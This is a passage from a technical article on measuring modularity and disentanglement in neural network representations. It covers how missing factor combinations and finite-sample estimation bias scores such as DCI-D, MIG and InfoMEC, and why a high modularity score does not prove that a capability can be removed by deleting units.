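When the factors were independent, R² roughly equaled the share of factors kept. When the omitted factor was the cube of a retained one, R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1, because a predictor could recover the omitted factor from the remaining unit. MIG and the InfoMEC scores still fell. When the omitted factor depended on two others, every score behaved as it did with independent factors. The retained units did contain the information in this case, so R² fell because the predictor failed to learn the relationship.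 The mean correlation coefficient was 1 in every case, even when only one of ten factors was kept, because it compares only matched pairs.

For DCI-D with independent factors, the paper includes a proof that the score stays at 1 however many factors are omitted, but this contradicts its own experiment, in which the score steadily declines. The proof assumes that a factor that can't be predicted has only zeros in the importance table. Many tree-based predictors instead scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, even if they have fitted only noise. If five of ten factors are kept and the noise is spread evenly, this scaling would lower DCI-D to 0.35, which may explain the decline.

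A practical remedy is to remove factors from the list until none of them is a function of the rest, but the result depends on which factors are kept. In the circuit, a unit that tracks voltage is modular if the list is current and voltage, but mixed if the list is current and temperature. Joshi and colleagues note that both descriptions are valid, and that one can't tell from the representation alone which is appropriate.

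### Missing corners and what networks learn

Missing combinations also affect whether networks develop modular units, because they can make mixed units use less energy than modular ones. Dorrell and colleagues formalize this argument with a theorem about a linear autoencoder, a network that linearly encodes its factors in a layer of units and linearly decodes them. The units must be non-negative, the reconstruction must be perfect, and training penalizes squared activity and squared weights.

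Shift each factor so that its mean is 0, and flip it if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest. For two factors, the best code is modular exactly when every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

The left side is the part of the energy that depends on mixing the factors in one unit, and the right side is the corresponding energy for two separate units. The minimum on the left is taken over all combinations that occur, however rarely. Correlation still has some effect because the covariance depends on how often each combination occurs. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't affect the comparison.

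In the two-factor example, where A and B agree nine times in ten, code the values as −1 and 1, which gives a covariance of 0.8. The strongest candidate for a mixture is A − B. Its minimum is −2, so the left side is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the right side is 2. Separate units are therefore more efficient, and the same holds for every other pair of weights. It would hold at any level of agreement short of 100 percent, because all four combinations of values would still occur.

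The condition fails for the three equally likely cells from the start of this section. A unit with activity 1 − A − B is 1 at (0,0) and 0 at the other two combinations, so its average squared activity is 1/3. Separate copies of A and B have an average squared activity of 1/3 each, or 2/3 together. The network still needs further units to tell A and B apart, but including some of this mixed unit lowers the total average squared activity. An empty cell can therefore lead to mixing as well as hide it.

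A simpler condition, that every corner of the factors' joint range occurs, is enough to guarantee modular units. Dorrell and colleagues state it formally for pairs of factors, but with three or more factors, checking each pair is not enough. The factors A, B and C above, where C is 1 when A and B differ, fill all four corners of every pair. A unit with activity 2 − A − B − C is 2 when all three factors are 0, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Its energy is 4 × ¼ = 1, compared with a total of 1.5 for three units that each copy one factor, so the full theorem predicts mixing here.

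The best code can be modular even if part of a corner is empty. For two uncorrelated factors that each range from −1 to 1, the lowest sum in the data has to be below about −1.41, but it doesn't have to reach −2. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset so close to such a boundary that removing one data point changed the best code from modular to mixed. Across many random datasets, the theorem predicted which codes would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

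### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

Most networks are not linear, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more widely. They changed the training data in three ways:

- removing combinations from a corner of the joint range
- removing combinations from the middle
- adding correlation while keeping every combination

For a fair comparison, they matched these by how dependent the factors became. They measured dependence as the sum of the factors' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, divided by the largest value that difference could have. It is 0 for independent factors. They scored the networks with CInfoM.

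In the "what-where" task, the network received an image of 9 by 9 pixels with one pixel on. It had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for which of nine regions the pixel was in and one for its position within that region. The network had 25 hidden units with the same non-negativity and energy constraints. When the two factors were independent, separate groups of units encoded them. Networks without the constraints mixed the factors even when they were independent.

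Removing one of the 81 images from a corner did not break modularity, but removing more produced mixed units. The other changes affected modularity much less. Even when the researchers removed images along the diagonals, from the middle out to one image in each of the four corners, the units did not become mixed. An empty cell therefore does not always change what a network learns, but it always leaves the unit's response to that combination untested.

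The second task was to reconstruct three factors, each with 21 possible values, from a layer of six units in a nonlinear autoencoder. For the third, Dorrell and colleagues used Isaac3D, a dataset of realistic rendered scenes. They varied six of its nine factors, which gave 12,288 images, and trained the autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, which restricts each unit to a few discrete values. In both tasks, removing the corners of the data again lowered CInfoM far more than removing central data or adding correlation at the same level of dependence. The scoring alone can't explain this drop, because a purely modular unit keeps a CInfoM of 1 whichever combinations are missing.

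Another experiment shows that most of the joint range can be empty without causing mixing. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce two cosine waves. When one frequency was twice the other, the units mixed the two waves. In this case the waves are never both at −1, because the faster wave is at 1 whenever the slower one is at either extreme. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the units were modular, and the waves come arbitrarily close to every pair of values. With a ratio such as 3 to 2, the waves trace only a thin curve through the square of possible values, but the units were still modular because the curve passes close enough to the corners.

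These results apply to networks trained with a penalty on activity. ReLU units, which can't go below zero, and penalties on large weights are both common in machine learning, but in the theory the activity penalty is what favors separate units over mixed ones. A network trained without that penalty may therefore not develop modular units, even when the factors have a full joint range.

### Measuring how full the joint range is

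For a few discrete factors, counting the empty cells is enough. For continuous factors, the count depends on the width of the bins, and a distance is more useful. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, call the support of range-independent variables factorized. They measure departures from range independence with the Hausdorff distance, which takes three steps:

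1. List every combination of the values that occur for each variable.
2. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest one that actually occurs.
3. Take the largest of these distances.

In the two-factor example, the distance is 0 because all four cells occur. With the three equally likely cells, it is 1 because (1,1) is one step from the nearest observed combination. The distance does not depend on how often each combination occurs, so a single example in the empty cell, even a mislabelled one, would reduce it to 0.

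The list in step 1 soon becomes too long for any dataset of realistic size to fill. Roth and colleagues therefore calculate the distance for each pair of variables and add up the results. This misses constraints that involve three factors. For A, B and C above, the pairwise total is 0, but the distance for all three together is 1.

It is also hard to tell from the distance where the gap lies. Suppose two factors range from 0 to 1, and the data lack the corner where their sum is below 0.5. The distance is 0.35. If the data instead lack a square of the same area in the middle, the distance is 0.18. Both gaps limit what a score can test, but in the experiments with nonlinear networks, a missing corner caused far more mixing.

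Roth and colleagues apply the measure to a network's units, which requires no factor labels, and add it to the training objective as a penalty. In one test on Shapes3D, they correlated one factor with all the others in the training data, and the penalty raised a β-VAE's median DCI-D on uncorrelated test images from 0.38 to 0.64. The same comparison gave smaller rises on dSprites (0.11 to 0.16) and MPI3D (0.12 to 0.16). Networks whose units scored lower on the measure also tended to have better disentanglement scores on test data, although this relationship weakened as the training factors became more correlated.

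To find out what a modularity score can't test, however, one has to calculate the distance on the factor labels rather than the units, which can give a different answer. With the three equally likely cells, a perfect code of A and B has a distance of 1, because its units have the same missing combination as the factors. A code with A + 2B in one unit and a constant in the other has a distance of 0, although it mixes the factors completely. When some combinations of factors are missing, the penalty can therefore favour a mixed code over a modular one.

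### How one model handled unseen combinations

A network may still respond sensibly to combinations of factors that its training data lacked, and the only way to find out is to test it on some. Träuble and colleagues could do this because Shapes3D contains images of every combination, including those that their correlated training sample left out. In the strongly correlated sample, a large object seen at a small azimuth had a probability of zero to numerical precision.

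They examined the model with the best DCI score, in which two units mixed size and azimuth. The model reconstructed images of the unseen combinations correctly. To see how it encoded these images, the researchers plotted the activity of the two units against each other. In the training images, points with equal size lay along one set of lines and points with equal azimuth along another. The unseen images fell in the expected places on the grid formed by extending these lines beyond the training data. The two units still mixed size and azimuth for these images.

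This model had evidently learned something regular enough to extend to new combinations, unlike a unit that computes "A and not B", whose response to A disappears when B is 1. But the training sample didn't guarantee that it would. The analysis is qualitative and centres on one model, chosen because it had separated all the other factors well. Träuble and colleagues show similar plots for some other models, including some where colour was a correlated factor, but they don't report how often such extrapolation fails.

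### A procedure for checking the data

The check takes little work compared with computing the scores, and should come before them:

1. Tabulate how often each combination of factor values occurs. If there are too many factors for a full table, start with all the pairs, then add larger groups of factors that might constrain one another. Ten binary factors have 45 pairs, with 180 cells in total.
2. List the empty cells. For continuous factors, scale each one to the same range and record the largest gaps.
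3. Calculate how much uncertainty about each factor remains once the others are known. If it is zero, remove or merge factors before using CInfoM.
4. Where possible, generate inputs for the empty cells, record the units' activity, and compute the score again with those cells included.
5. If that isn't possible, limit the claim to the combinations that occurred.

Step 4 is easy with rendered images and often possible with text, where someone can write an example that combines two features never found together. It is harder with photographs, because an edited image may differ from the originals in other ways that also affect the unit. Some combinations can't be produced. In circuits of the kind described above, voltage always equals current times resistance, so there is no true response to measure for any other combination of the three. The remedy in such cases is a shorter list of factors.

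When a combination is possible but missing from the data, one can still calculate how much it might matter by filling the empty cell with each activity the unit could plausibly have there and computing the score each time. For the unit in the opening example, if all four cells have equal weight, an activity of 1 at (1,1) gives a CInfoM of 1 and an activity of 0 gives a CInfoM of 0. The observed score of 1 therefore places no limit on the score with all four cells. The data support only the claim that the unit follows A when B is 0.

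One missing combination matters less when the factors have more values. Suppose A and B have three values each, and a noise-free unit copies A in eight of the nine combinations, but the ninth is never observed. If the unit's activity in the ninth is one of the three values it takes elsewhere, its CInfoM over all nine combinations, weighted equally, is 1 if it copies A there too and 0.63 if it doesn't. A researcher could then report that the unit mostly encodes A, and name the one combination in which it might not.

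## Estimating the scores from a finite recording

The worked examples used exact probabilities, but a researcher has only a finite set of samples, each with its factor values and the activity of every unit. When the units and factors all take a few discrete values, the researcher can estimate the information matrix by counting how often those values occur together. Most units are continuous, though, so the researcher must choose an estimation method, and this choice can determine whether a unit looks modular or mixed.

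### Binning

The simplest method is to sort a unit's activity into bins and treat the bin number as a discrete variable. It overestimates the information, because in a finite sample even an unrelated unit has slightly different shares of each factor value in different bins. A standard result from statistics gives the average size of this error. If the unit and the factor are independent, 2n ln 2 times the estimated information in bits roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of (bins − 1)(values − 1). Therefore

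chance information ≈ (bins − 1)(values − 1) / (2n ln 2)

where n is the number of examples and "values" is the number of values the factor can take. With 1,000 examples, 20 bins and a binary factor, this comes to 19/1,386 = 0.014 bits.

One entry of 0.014 bits hardly matters, but InfoM adds up the entries for all the factors. Take ten independent binary factors and a continuous unit whose sign shows the value of one of them exactly. Its true InfoM is 1. With the chance information about the other nine factors included, the estimate is:

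| Bins | InfoM, 1,000 examples | InfoM, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Too few bins cause the opposite error. If a unit copies a factor with ten equally likely values, sorting its activity into five bins reduces the information from 3.32 bits to 2.32. The position of the bin edges matters too. With bins of equal width, one extreme activity can leave almost all the other examples in a single bin. Hsu and colleagues computed InfoM and InfoC for three models under different binning strategies, found that the strategy drastically affected the scores, and saw no clear way to choose one.

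### Nearest neighbours

The KSG method, named after the initials of its three inventors, uses distances between examples instead of bins. Hsu and colleagues use a variant that Brian Ross published in 2014, which handles continuous units and discrete factors:

1. Take one example and find the k-th closest activity among the other examples with the same factor value.
2. Count how many examples with any factor value lie within that distance. Call this number m.
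3. Repeat this for every example and calculate

I(z;s) ≈ ψ(n) + ψ(k) − average ψ(nₛ) − average ψ(m)

Here nₛ is the number of examples with the same factor value, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing the result by ln 2 gives bits.

If a unit completely separates the two values of a fair binary factor, all the nearby examples have the same value, so m equals k. The formula then reduces to ψ(n) − ψ(n/2), which is about 1 bit. If the unit is unrelated to the factor, about twice as many examples fall within the same distance, so m is about 2k and the estimate is close to 0.

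Hsu and colleagues set k to 3 and found that InfoM and InfoC barely changed with other values. But the method has trouble with ties. Many units in neural networks have an activity of exactly 0 on a large share of inputs, so the distances between those examples are also 0. Software often adds a tiny amount of noise to break the ties. It may also replace negative estimates with 0, which brings back a small upward bias.

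### Inactive units

The KSG estimate doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activity, so a unit that varies by a millionth can seem as informative as one that varies by a thousand. On MPI3D, for example, Hsu and colleagues found that two nearly constant units in a β-TCVAE had substantial estimated information about background colour and camera height. Changing these units had no visible effect on the decoded images.

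This is why InfoMEC drops inactive units. A discrete unit is inactive if its value never changes in the sample, and a continuous unit is inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest range of any unit. For a β-VAE trained on Falcor3D, a dataset of rendered scenes, dropping inactive units raised InfoM from 0.47 to 0.71 and InfoC from 0.51 to 0.70, which is often more than the difference between training methods.

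Hsu and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, and it is sensitive to outliers. A unit's range depends on its two most extreme examples, and the rule compares every unit with the one with the widest range. If one unit's range is a hundred times that of the others, the rule drops all the others. Papers should therefore report the threshold and the number of units kept along with the scores.

### Estimates from predictors

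A third approach is to train a predictor and measure how much a unit improves its predictions. The result is called V-information, where V is the set of allowed predictors. Linear V-information allows only linear or logistic regression, so it leaves out any information these models can't use.

Suppose an animal is equally likely to be at any of nine positions on a track, and a unit is active only at the fifth. The unit shares 0.50 bits of mutual information with position. A linear regression that treats position as a number finds no relationship, because the average position is 5 whether the unit is active or not. A logistic regression that treats the nine positions as categories recovers all 0.50 bits. The linear estimate therefore depends on how the researcher codes the factor as well as on the unit.

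Testing whether a factor is linearly readable is appropriate when the network itself reads the units linearly, as in the supervised tasks for which Dorrell and colleagues developed the linear version of CInfoM. It is a poor test for a middle layer, since later layers can use information that a linear predictor misses, so a linear estimate of zero there doesn't show that the network ignores the factor.

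Like the ordinary CInfoM, the linear version conditions on the other factors by subtracting one estimate from another. This works only if the predictor models the factors jointly. If it predicts each factor separately and adds up the losses, the terms for the other factors cancel, and the score is not conditioned on them. In the two-factor example, a copy of A would then get an R² of 0.64 for B instead of 0.

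Overfitting can also inflate InfoE, because it measures the fit on the same examples that trained the predictor, with no penalty on large weights. If m units are pure noise, a linear regression fitted to n examples has an average R² of m/(n − 1). This is negligible for the 18 units and 10,000 examples in Hsu and colleagues' largest case, but it is 0.5 for 4,096 units and 8,192 examples. Once there are as many units as examples, the regression fits noise perfectly.

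### Why conditioning takes more data

To estimate I(z;A|B), one has to compare examples that have the same value of B. With more factors, the examples must match on every other factor, and the number of combinations multiplies. The chance information multiplies with it:

chance information ≈ (bins − 1)(values − 1) × (combinations of the other factors) / (2n ln 2)

For binary factors and 20 bins, keeping this error below 0.01 bits requires roughly the following numbers of examples:

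| Other factors | Combinations | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 22,000 |
| 9 | 512 | 700,000 |

These figures assume that all combinations are equally common. When the factors are correlated, the rare combinations need even larger samples.

Nearest-neighbour estimation doesn't remove the problem. Dorrell and colleagues treat each combination of factor values as one value of a single discrete variable. With k = 3, every combination needs at least four examples, so ten binary factors require at least 4,096 examples even if the data are balanced. In a rendered dataset with one image per combination, no two examples match on all factors, so the estimator has no neighbours to compare for a continuous unit.

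Conditioning only on the factors correlated with the one of interest requires less data than conditioning on all the others. If the omitted factors are independent of all the factors that remain, leaving them out doesn't make a modular unit look mixed. But it can hide a dependence that appears only in combination with an omitted factor.

### When the true value is infinite

With continuous factors, more data may not help, because the conditional mutual information itself can be infinite. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) study a variable that two others determine exactly, as two factors determine the activity of a noise-free unit. They prove that the conditional mutual information between the variable and one of the two, given the other, is infinite whenever fixing the other still leaves the variable a continuous range of values. It is zero if only a single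 value remains.

A and B together determine the unit's activity exactly. If the activity can still vary over a continuous range once B is known, learning A fixes infinitely many more binary digits of its value, and each digit adds another bit of information. Even a very weak dependence on A therefore carries infinite information. The information is finite only if the unit takes a limited number of values or the factor is discrete, in which case the factor's entropy is the upper limit.

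Any finite estimate for such a unit reflects the method used. Take the unit A + 0.01B, where A and B are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and sort its activity into bins of equal width:

| Bin width | Bits about A, B known | Bits about B, A known | Resulting modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 0.25 |

The last column applies the CInfoM formula to the two amounts of information. As the bins become narrower, the score falls towards 0, although the unit stays the same. The KSG method for two continuous variables has a similar problem. For a perfect copy of a continuous factor, it estimates about 8.6 bits from 1,000 examples with k = 3, and one more bit each time the recording doubles in length.

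Adding noise to the unit makes the information finite, but the noise may then determine the value. Bian and Bollt show this for functions that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number and keep the fractional part. With uniform noise, the information depended only on the size of the noise, not on the multiplier. They recommend using bins of a fixed width instead. With 300 bins, functions with larger multipliers carried less information, so the relative values were meaningful even though the absolute ones were not. Their general formula is still a conjecture, supported by numerical tests.

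For modularity, it makes sense to set the bin width to the smallest change in activity that matters to the rest of the network, and to use that width for every model in the comparison. In brain recordings, the noise is part of the system under study, so it sets a natural limit on precision.

### More units than factors

Most of the codes that researchers built to test the scores had roughly as many units as factors. Joshi and colleagues also tested codes with more, using five independent factors and 1,000 samples. They compared four ways of building the larger codes:

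| Code | Effect of adding units |
|---|---|
| scaled copies of single factors | MCC, DCI-D and R² stay stable |
| a nonlinear copy of each factor, with nonlinear mixtures in the extra units | R² falls sharply |
| each unit a linear mixture of the factors | DCI-D rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
| each factor split among several units of its own | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65, DCI-D stays near 1 |

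The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) falls for the split code because no single unit encodes the whole factor, even though each unit is perfectly modular.

The rise in DCI-D is the more worrying result, as all the units were mixtures throughout. It occurred as the ratio of units to factors went from 1.5 to 10, though the set-up that Joshi and colleagues describe stops at 3, so the figure for 10 deserves some caution. A likely explanation is that a larger code gives the predictor more units to choose from. With five factors, the random mixture closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it when there are seven or eight mixtures, and about 0.9 when there are fifty. The predictor can rely on the few closest units, and DCI-D gives little weight to the rest.

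In a large code, a high DCI-D shows that the units the predictor relied on each encode mostly one factor, but a typical unit may not. Comparing this weighted average with an unweighted average over all units that carry real information would show how much the score depends on the weighting.

### Scores for pure noise

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the code with random numbers unrelated to the factors. With half as many units as samples, and as many factors as units, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.83. With equal numbers of units and samples, it was about 0.95. DCI-D also rose, though less, and MIG and InfoMEC were clearly above 0. R² stayed close to 0 because they computed it on held-out data.

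The mean correlation coefficient is high because it picks the best match for each factor. Among m unrelated units, the largest chance correlation with a factor is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of units to samples governs the error, and warn against using the coefficient when the ratio exceeds 0.1. Their formula doesn't support a general rule like this, because the number of units, m, appears only inside a logarithm. The predictions they print beside their results match a code of ten units with 10 to 100 samples. For 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, where the ratio is again one half, the formula gives only 0.05.

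The score of 0.83 is surprisingly high even for ten units and 20 samples, because the best of ten chance correlations would average about 0.43, and the matching can't do better than that on average. The effective sample was probably smaller than 20. The experiment shows that noise can score very well in tiny samples, but one should not expect 0.83 from a large network with the same ratio of units to samples.

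### Language models with thousands of units

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a Llama language model with 4,096 units, tested on a few hundred samples. With 300 samples, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.24 for the mean correlation coefficient. Getting it below 0.05 takes about 6,700 samples. That is feasible for text, so this particular score could still be usable for language models.

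InfoM has a different problem, which more data doesn't solve. It divides a unit's largest entry by the sum of all its entries, and for a noise unit these are all chance values that shrink together as the sample grows. With two independent binary factors and a binary noise unit, InfoM averages 0.64 however long the recording is. If 96 of 4,096 units encode the two factors and the other 4,000 are such noise units, the average over all units barely reflects how the 96 encode the factors. It is 0.65 if they are perfectly modular and 0.62 if each encodes both factors equally.

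Researchers often re-express a language model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, which produces an even larger set of units that are mostly inactive. If one of these units is active on one word in a thousand, it will be active only about ten times in a sample of 10,000 words, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 10,000. Neighbouring words in a document are also related, which reduces it further.

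### Checks to run

A random baseline shows how much of a score comes from the scoring method. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random or constant code with the same numbers of units, factors and samples. A network with random weights is a different kind of baseline, because its units still respond to the input. Comparing its score with the trained network's shows how much of the result is due to training.

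Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic baseline, since it keeps the actual activities:

1. Keep each example's factor values together as one row, so that the correlations among the factors survive.
2. Assign these rows to the examples at random and compute the whole information matrix again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and compare the real entries with the shuffled ones.

A researcher can subtract the average shuffled entry from each real entry and drop units whose entries never exceed chance. With thousands of units, the researcher should base the cut-off on the largest entry in each shuffled matrix, because a 5 percent cut-off for single entries would let through about 200 of 4,000 noise units for every factor. For conditional information, the shuffle must swap a factor's values only between examples that match on all other factors. If few examples match, the recording is too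 short for the conditional score.

The next check is to halve and double the number of bins, or to change k for the KSG method. Repeating the calculation on half the data also helps correct a binned estimate, since the information that appears by chance roughly doubles when the sample halves. If an entry is 0.50 bits on all the data and 0.54 on half, a better estimate is 2 × 0.50 − 0.54 = 0.46. An entry that keeps growing with more bins, even after this correction, may have no finite true value.

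Small samples also make the scores unstable. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, DCI-D needed about 500 samples to settle, and InfoM and MIG returned no value with 50 samples. Every score should therefore have a confidence interval. The usual bootstrap, which draws examples with replacement, is unsuitable for nearest-neighbour estimates because duplicates are at distance 0 from each other. Repeated random subsets without duplicates avoid this problem, as long as the interval is adjusted for their smaller size. For text, the subsets should consist of whole documents. Intervals across training runs, like those Hsu and colleagues report, measure how much the networks differ and can't replace an interval for a single network.

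Researchers should train any predictor on one part of the data and score it on another. They should also score a chosen unit on examples they didn't use to choose it. If they search thousands of units for the one that best encodes a factor, part of its apparent advantage is luck, and they need fresh examples to measure how much of it is real.

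## What a high score leaves unproved about removal

Suppose that a long recording covers every combination of factors, the list of factors is complete, and a unit gets a perfect modularity score. It is tempting to conclude that deleting the unit would remove whatever it encodes. But to say that a capability sits in removable units is a stronger claim, with three requirements:

1. Deleting the units destroys the capability.
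2. Deleting them leaves the network's other capabilities intact.
3. Nothing that remains makes the capability easy to rebuild, for example with a little retraining.

Modularity describes how a unit's activity depends on the factors, but the requirements for removal concern what the network can do, or could soon relearn, without the unit.

### Four codes that separate the scores from removal

Let A and B be independent fair coins, and suppose someone wants to remove a network's ability to report A.

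In the simplest counterexample, two units copy A and a third copies B. All three are modular, but deleting one copy of A loses nothing because the other remains. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a similar code for rectangles of length x and width y, with the units x, x², y and y³. Lengths are positive, so x² determines x, and deleting the first unit doesn't lose the length. A compactness score such as MIG detects this duplication.

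A unit can also copy A without affecting the output. If its outgoing weights are all zero, no later unit receives its activity, and deleting the unit changes nothing. If the network still outputs A, information about A must reach the output by another route, such as a connection that skips the layer. Modularity, compactness and explicitness can still all be perfect, because researchers compute them only from activities and factor values.

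The compactness scores also miss some redundancy. Let N be a fair coin that is not on the list of factors, such as an irrelevant detail of the input. One unit copies A, one copies B, one copies N, and the last is 1 when A and N differ (A XOR N). Neither the XOR unit nor N alone gives any information about A, but together they determine it, because the XOR unit equals A when N is 0 and the opposite of A when N is 1. The one-time pad in cryptography works the same way, with N as the key.

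Dropping units that carry no information about the listed factors removes the pair from the analysis here, though it is normally sensible. InfoM and MIG are then both 1. UniBound, however, falls to 0 for A because it compares the best unit with all the others together. Minimality averages only 0.5, but it would be just as low if the two extra units encoded unrelated details. A linear readout can't recover A from the pair, so any test of whether A survives needs a nonlinear predictor.

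A low score can also be misleading. The units A + B and A − B score 0 on every measure in the table below, yet A is easy to remove. Half the sum of the two units is A, and subtracting it from each leaves B in one unit and −B in the other. This operation is a projection, which deletes a direction in the space of activities instead of a unit.

| Units | InfoM | MIG's gap for A | UniBound for A | Result of removal |
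|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | deleting one copy loses nothing |
| A (unread), B | 1 | 1 | 1 | deleting the copy leaves the output unchanged |
| A, B, N, A XOR N | 1, without the last two | 1 | 0 | the last two units still determine A |
| A + B, A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 | a projection removes A and keeps B |

Modularity comes closest to ensuring that other capabilities survive removal, since deleting a unit that depends only on A can't erase a separate copy of B. But the deletion can still impair other tasks that depend on A. If the network must also output whether A and B differ, deleting its only copy of A destroys that ability, even though B's unit is untouched.

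Correlation also limits what any method of removal can achieve. If A and B agree nine times in ten, a network that keeps B can still guess A correctly 90 percent of the time. A fair test of removal must therefore use the examples in which A and B disagree, where guessing A from B is always wrong.

### Selective units and important units

For years, researchers have compared what single units encode with what happens when those units are removed, mostly in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured each unit's class selectivity, which is the difference between its average activity for the class that activates it most and its average activity for all other classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

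Morcos and colleagues then silenced each unit and recorded how much the network's error increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In one trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so silencing the more selective units tended to increase the error less. Mutual information with the class predicted the increase no better. That result is more relevant here because the information matrix contains the same quantity. However, the class is only one factor, and they did not test selectivity for other features of the images.

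Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show the damage done by deleting a unit. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the overall figure by 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was strongly related to the largest loss in any one class when that unit was deleted.

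This restores selectivity as a predictor of damage, but it doesn't show that deleting a unit cleanly removes one factor. The bed unit encodes one concept, but several classes depend on it. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's match to a visual concept predicted the largest class loss less well than its class selectivity did, and they infer that units matching a concept contribute to many classes. No single unit accounts for a whole class, either. Even deleting the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by only a little over 40 points on average.

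Later studies continued to disagree. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe two of them. In one, deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting other units. In the other, deleting a "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects. They suspect that redundancy explains some of the conflict, because an important property can look unimportant if a second copy remains after the first is deleted.

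Leavitt and Morcos avoided deleting units by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity. In one network they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy drop of about 2 percent. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved into weighted sums of units, as in the code with A + B and A − B, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

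These results show that a network can do well without selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) even suggests that selectivity may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. But whether a network needs to learn selective units is a different question from whether the ones it has can be removed without harm, and the answer to the second may change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units in early and intermediate layers matter much more during the first passes through the data than later, and calls those that remain a vestige. A unit can therefore keep a high score after the network has stopped relying on it.

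### Information that probes find and networks don't use

A probe is a classifier trained to read some property from a network's activity. Its main weakness is that it can succeed with information that the network doesn't use. The predictors behind DCI and the explicitness scores are probes, so they share this weakness.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this on M-BERT, a multilingual language model with 768 units per layer. They ranked the units by their importance for grammatical properties such as tense and gender, using three methods:

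- adding units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a classifier based on normal distributions
- training a linear classifier and comparing the sizes of its weights
- comparing each unit's average activity between the values of the property, with no classifier

When a probe had to predict a property from a few top-ranked units, the one-at-a-time ranking worked best. Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top-ranked units towards their typical activity for a different value of that property, and counted how often the predicted word changed only in that property, as from "sleeps" to "slept". On this test, the ranking without a classifier usually came first and the one-at-a-time ranking usually came last. For Spanish gender in an early layer, the ranking without a classifier changed 37 percent of words correctly with 50 units, while the one-at-a-time ranking changed 25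 percent with 80.

The comparison favours the classifier-free method, though, which won. That method picks the units whose averages differ most, and the intervention moves each unit in proportion to the same difference, so it changes those units most. The experiment is better evidence that a good probing result doesn't carry over to interventions than that the classifier-free method finds the units the model uses.

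A network can respond to units without needing them. Shifting the 50 units for Spanish gender produced errors in 49 percent of predictions, while setting the same units to zero produced errors in about 1 percent. The model's input included the word itself, which gave it plenty of other information to predict gender from. A test that only shifted the units would have suggested that the model depends on them.

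### Isolated concepts in language models

Many interpretability researchers now score the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model's own units, hoping that each will encode one concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats these autoencoders as linear probes without known labels. If that is right, they could, like other probes, find information that the model doesn't use.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly compared scores with interventions. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how strongly two concepts were correlated in the autoencoders' training data. They scored several kinds of autoencoder on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

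DCI-D, informativeness and explicitness were high, but completeness was low. Most units were therefore sensitive to one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. A probe generally needed about ten units before adding more stopped improving its predictions much. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a unit might affect its own concept too little, but would not affect the others.

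To test this, they took the unit most correlated with each concept value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest recorded activity. They used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the evidence for every concept value changed. They defined a unit's selectivity as the change for its own value divided by the sum of the changes for all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models. Each sum covers seven to nine values, so 0.25 means that a typical value of another concept changed roughly half as much as the intended one.

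The definition makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. Tense has only two values, so any change in the evidence for past tense brings an equal and opposite change for present tense, and the sum counts both. Five times the highest recorded activity is also far outside the model's normal range, whereas deletion normally sets a unit to a value it often takes. Deletion could therefore have smaller side effects. The experiment still shows that a high DCI-D doesn't rule out large side effects, at least for these four concepts and simple sentences.

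Each unit affected several concepts by itself. Correlated training data doesn't explain these side effects, since they were also widespread when the correlation was only 0.1. Interactions between units don't explain them either, because when Mueller and colleagues changed two units at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

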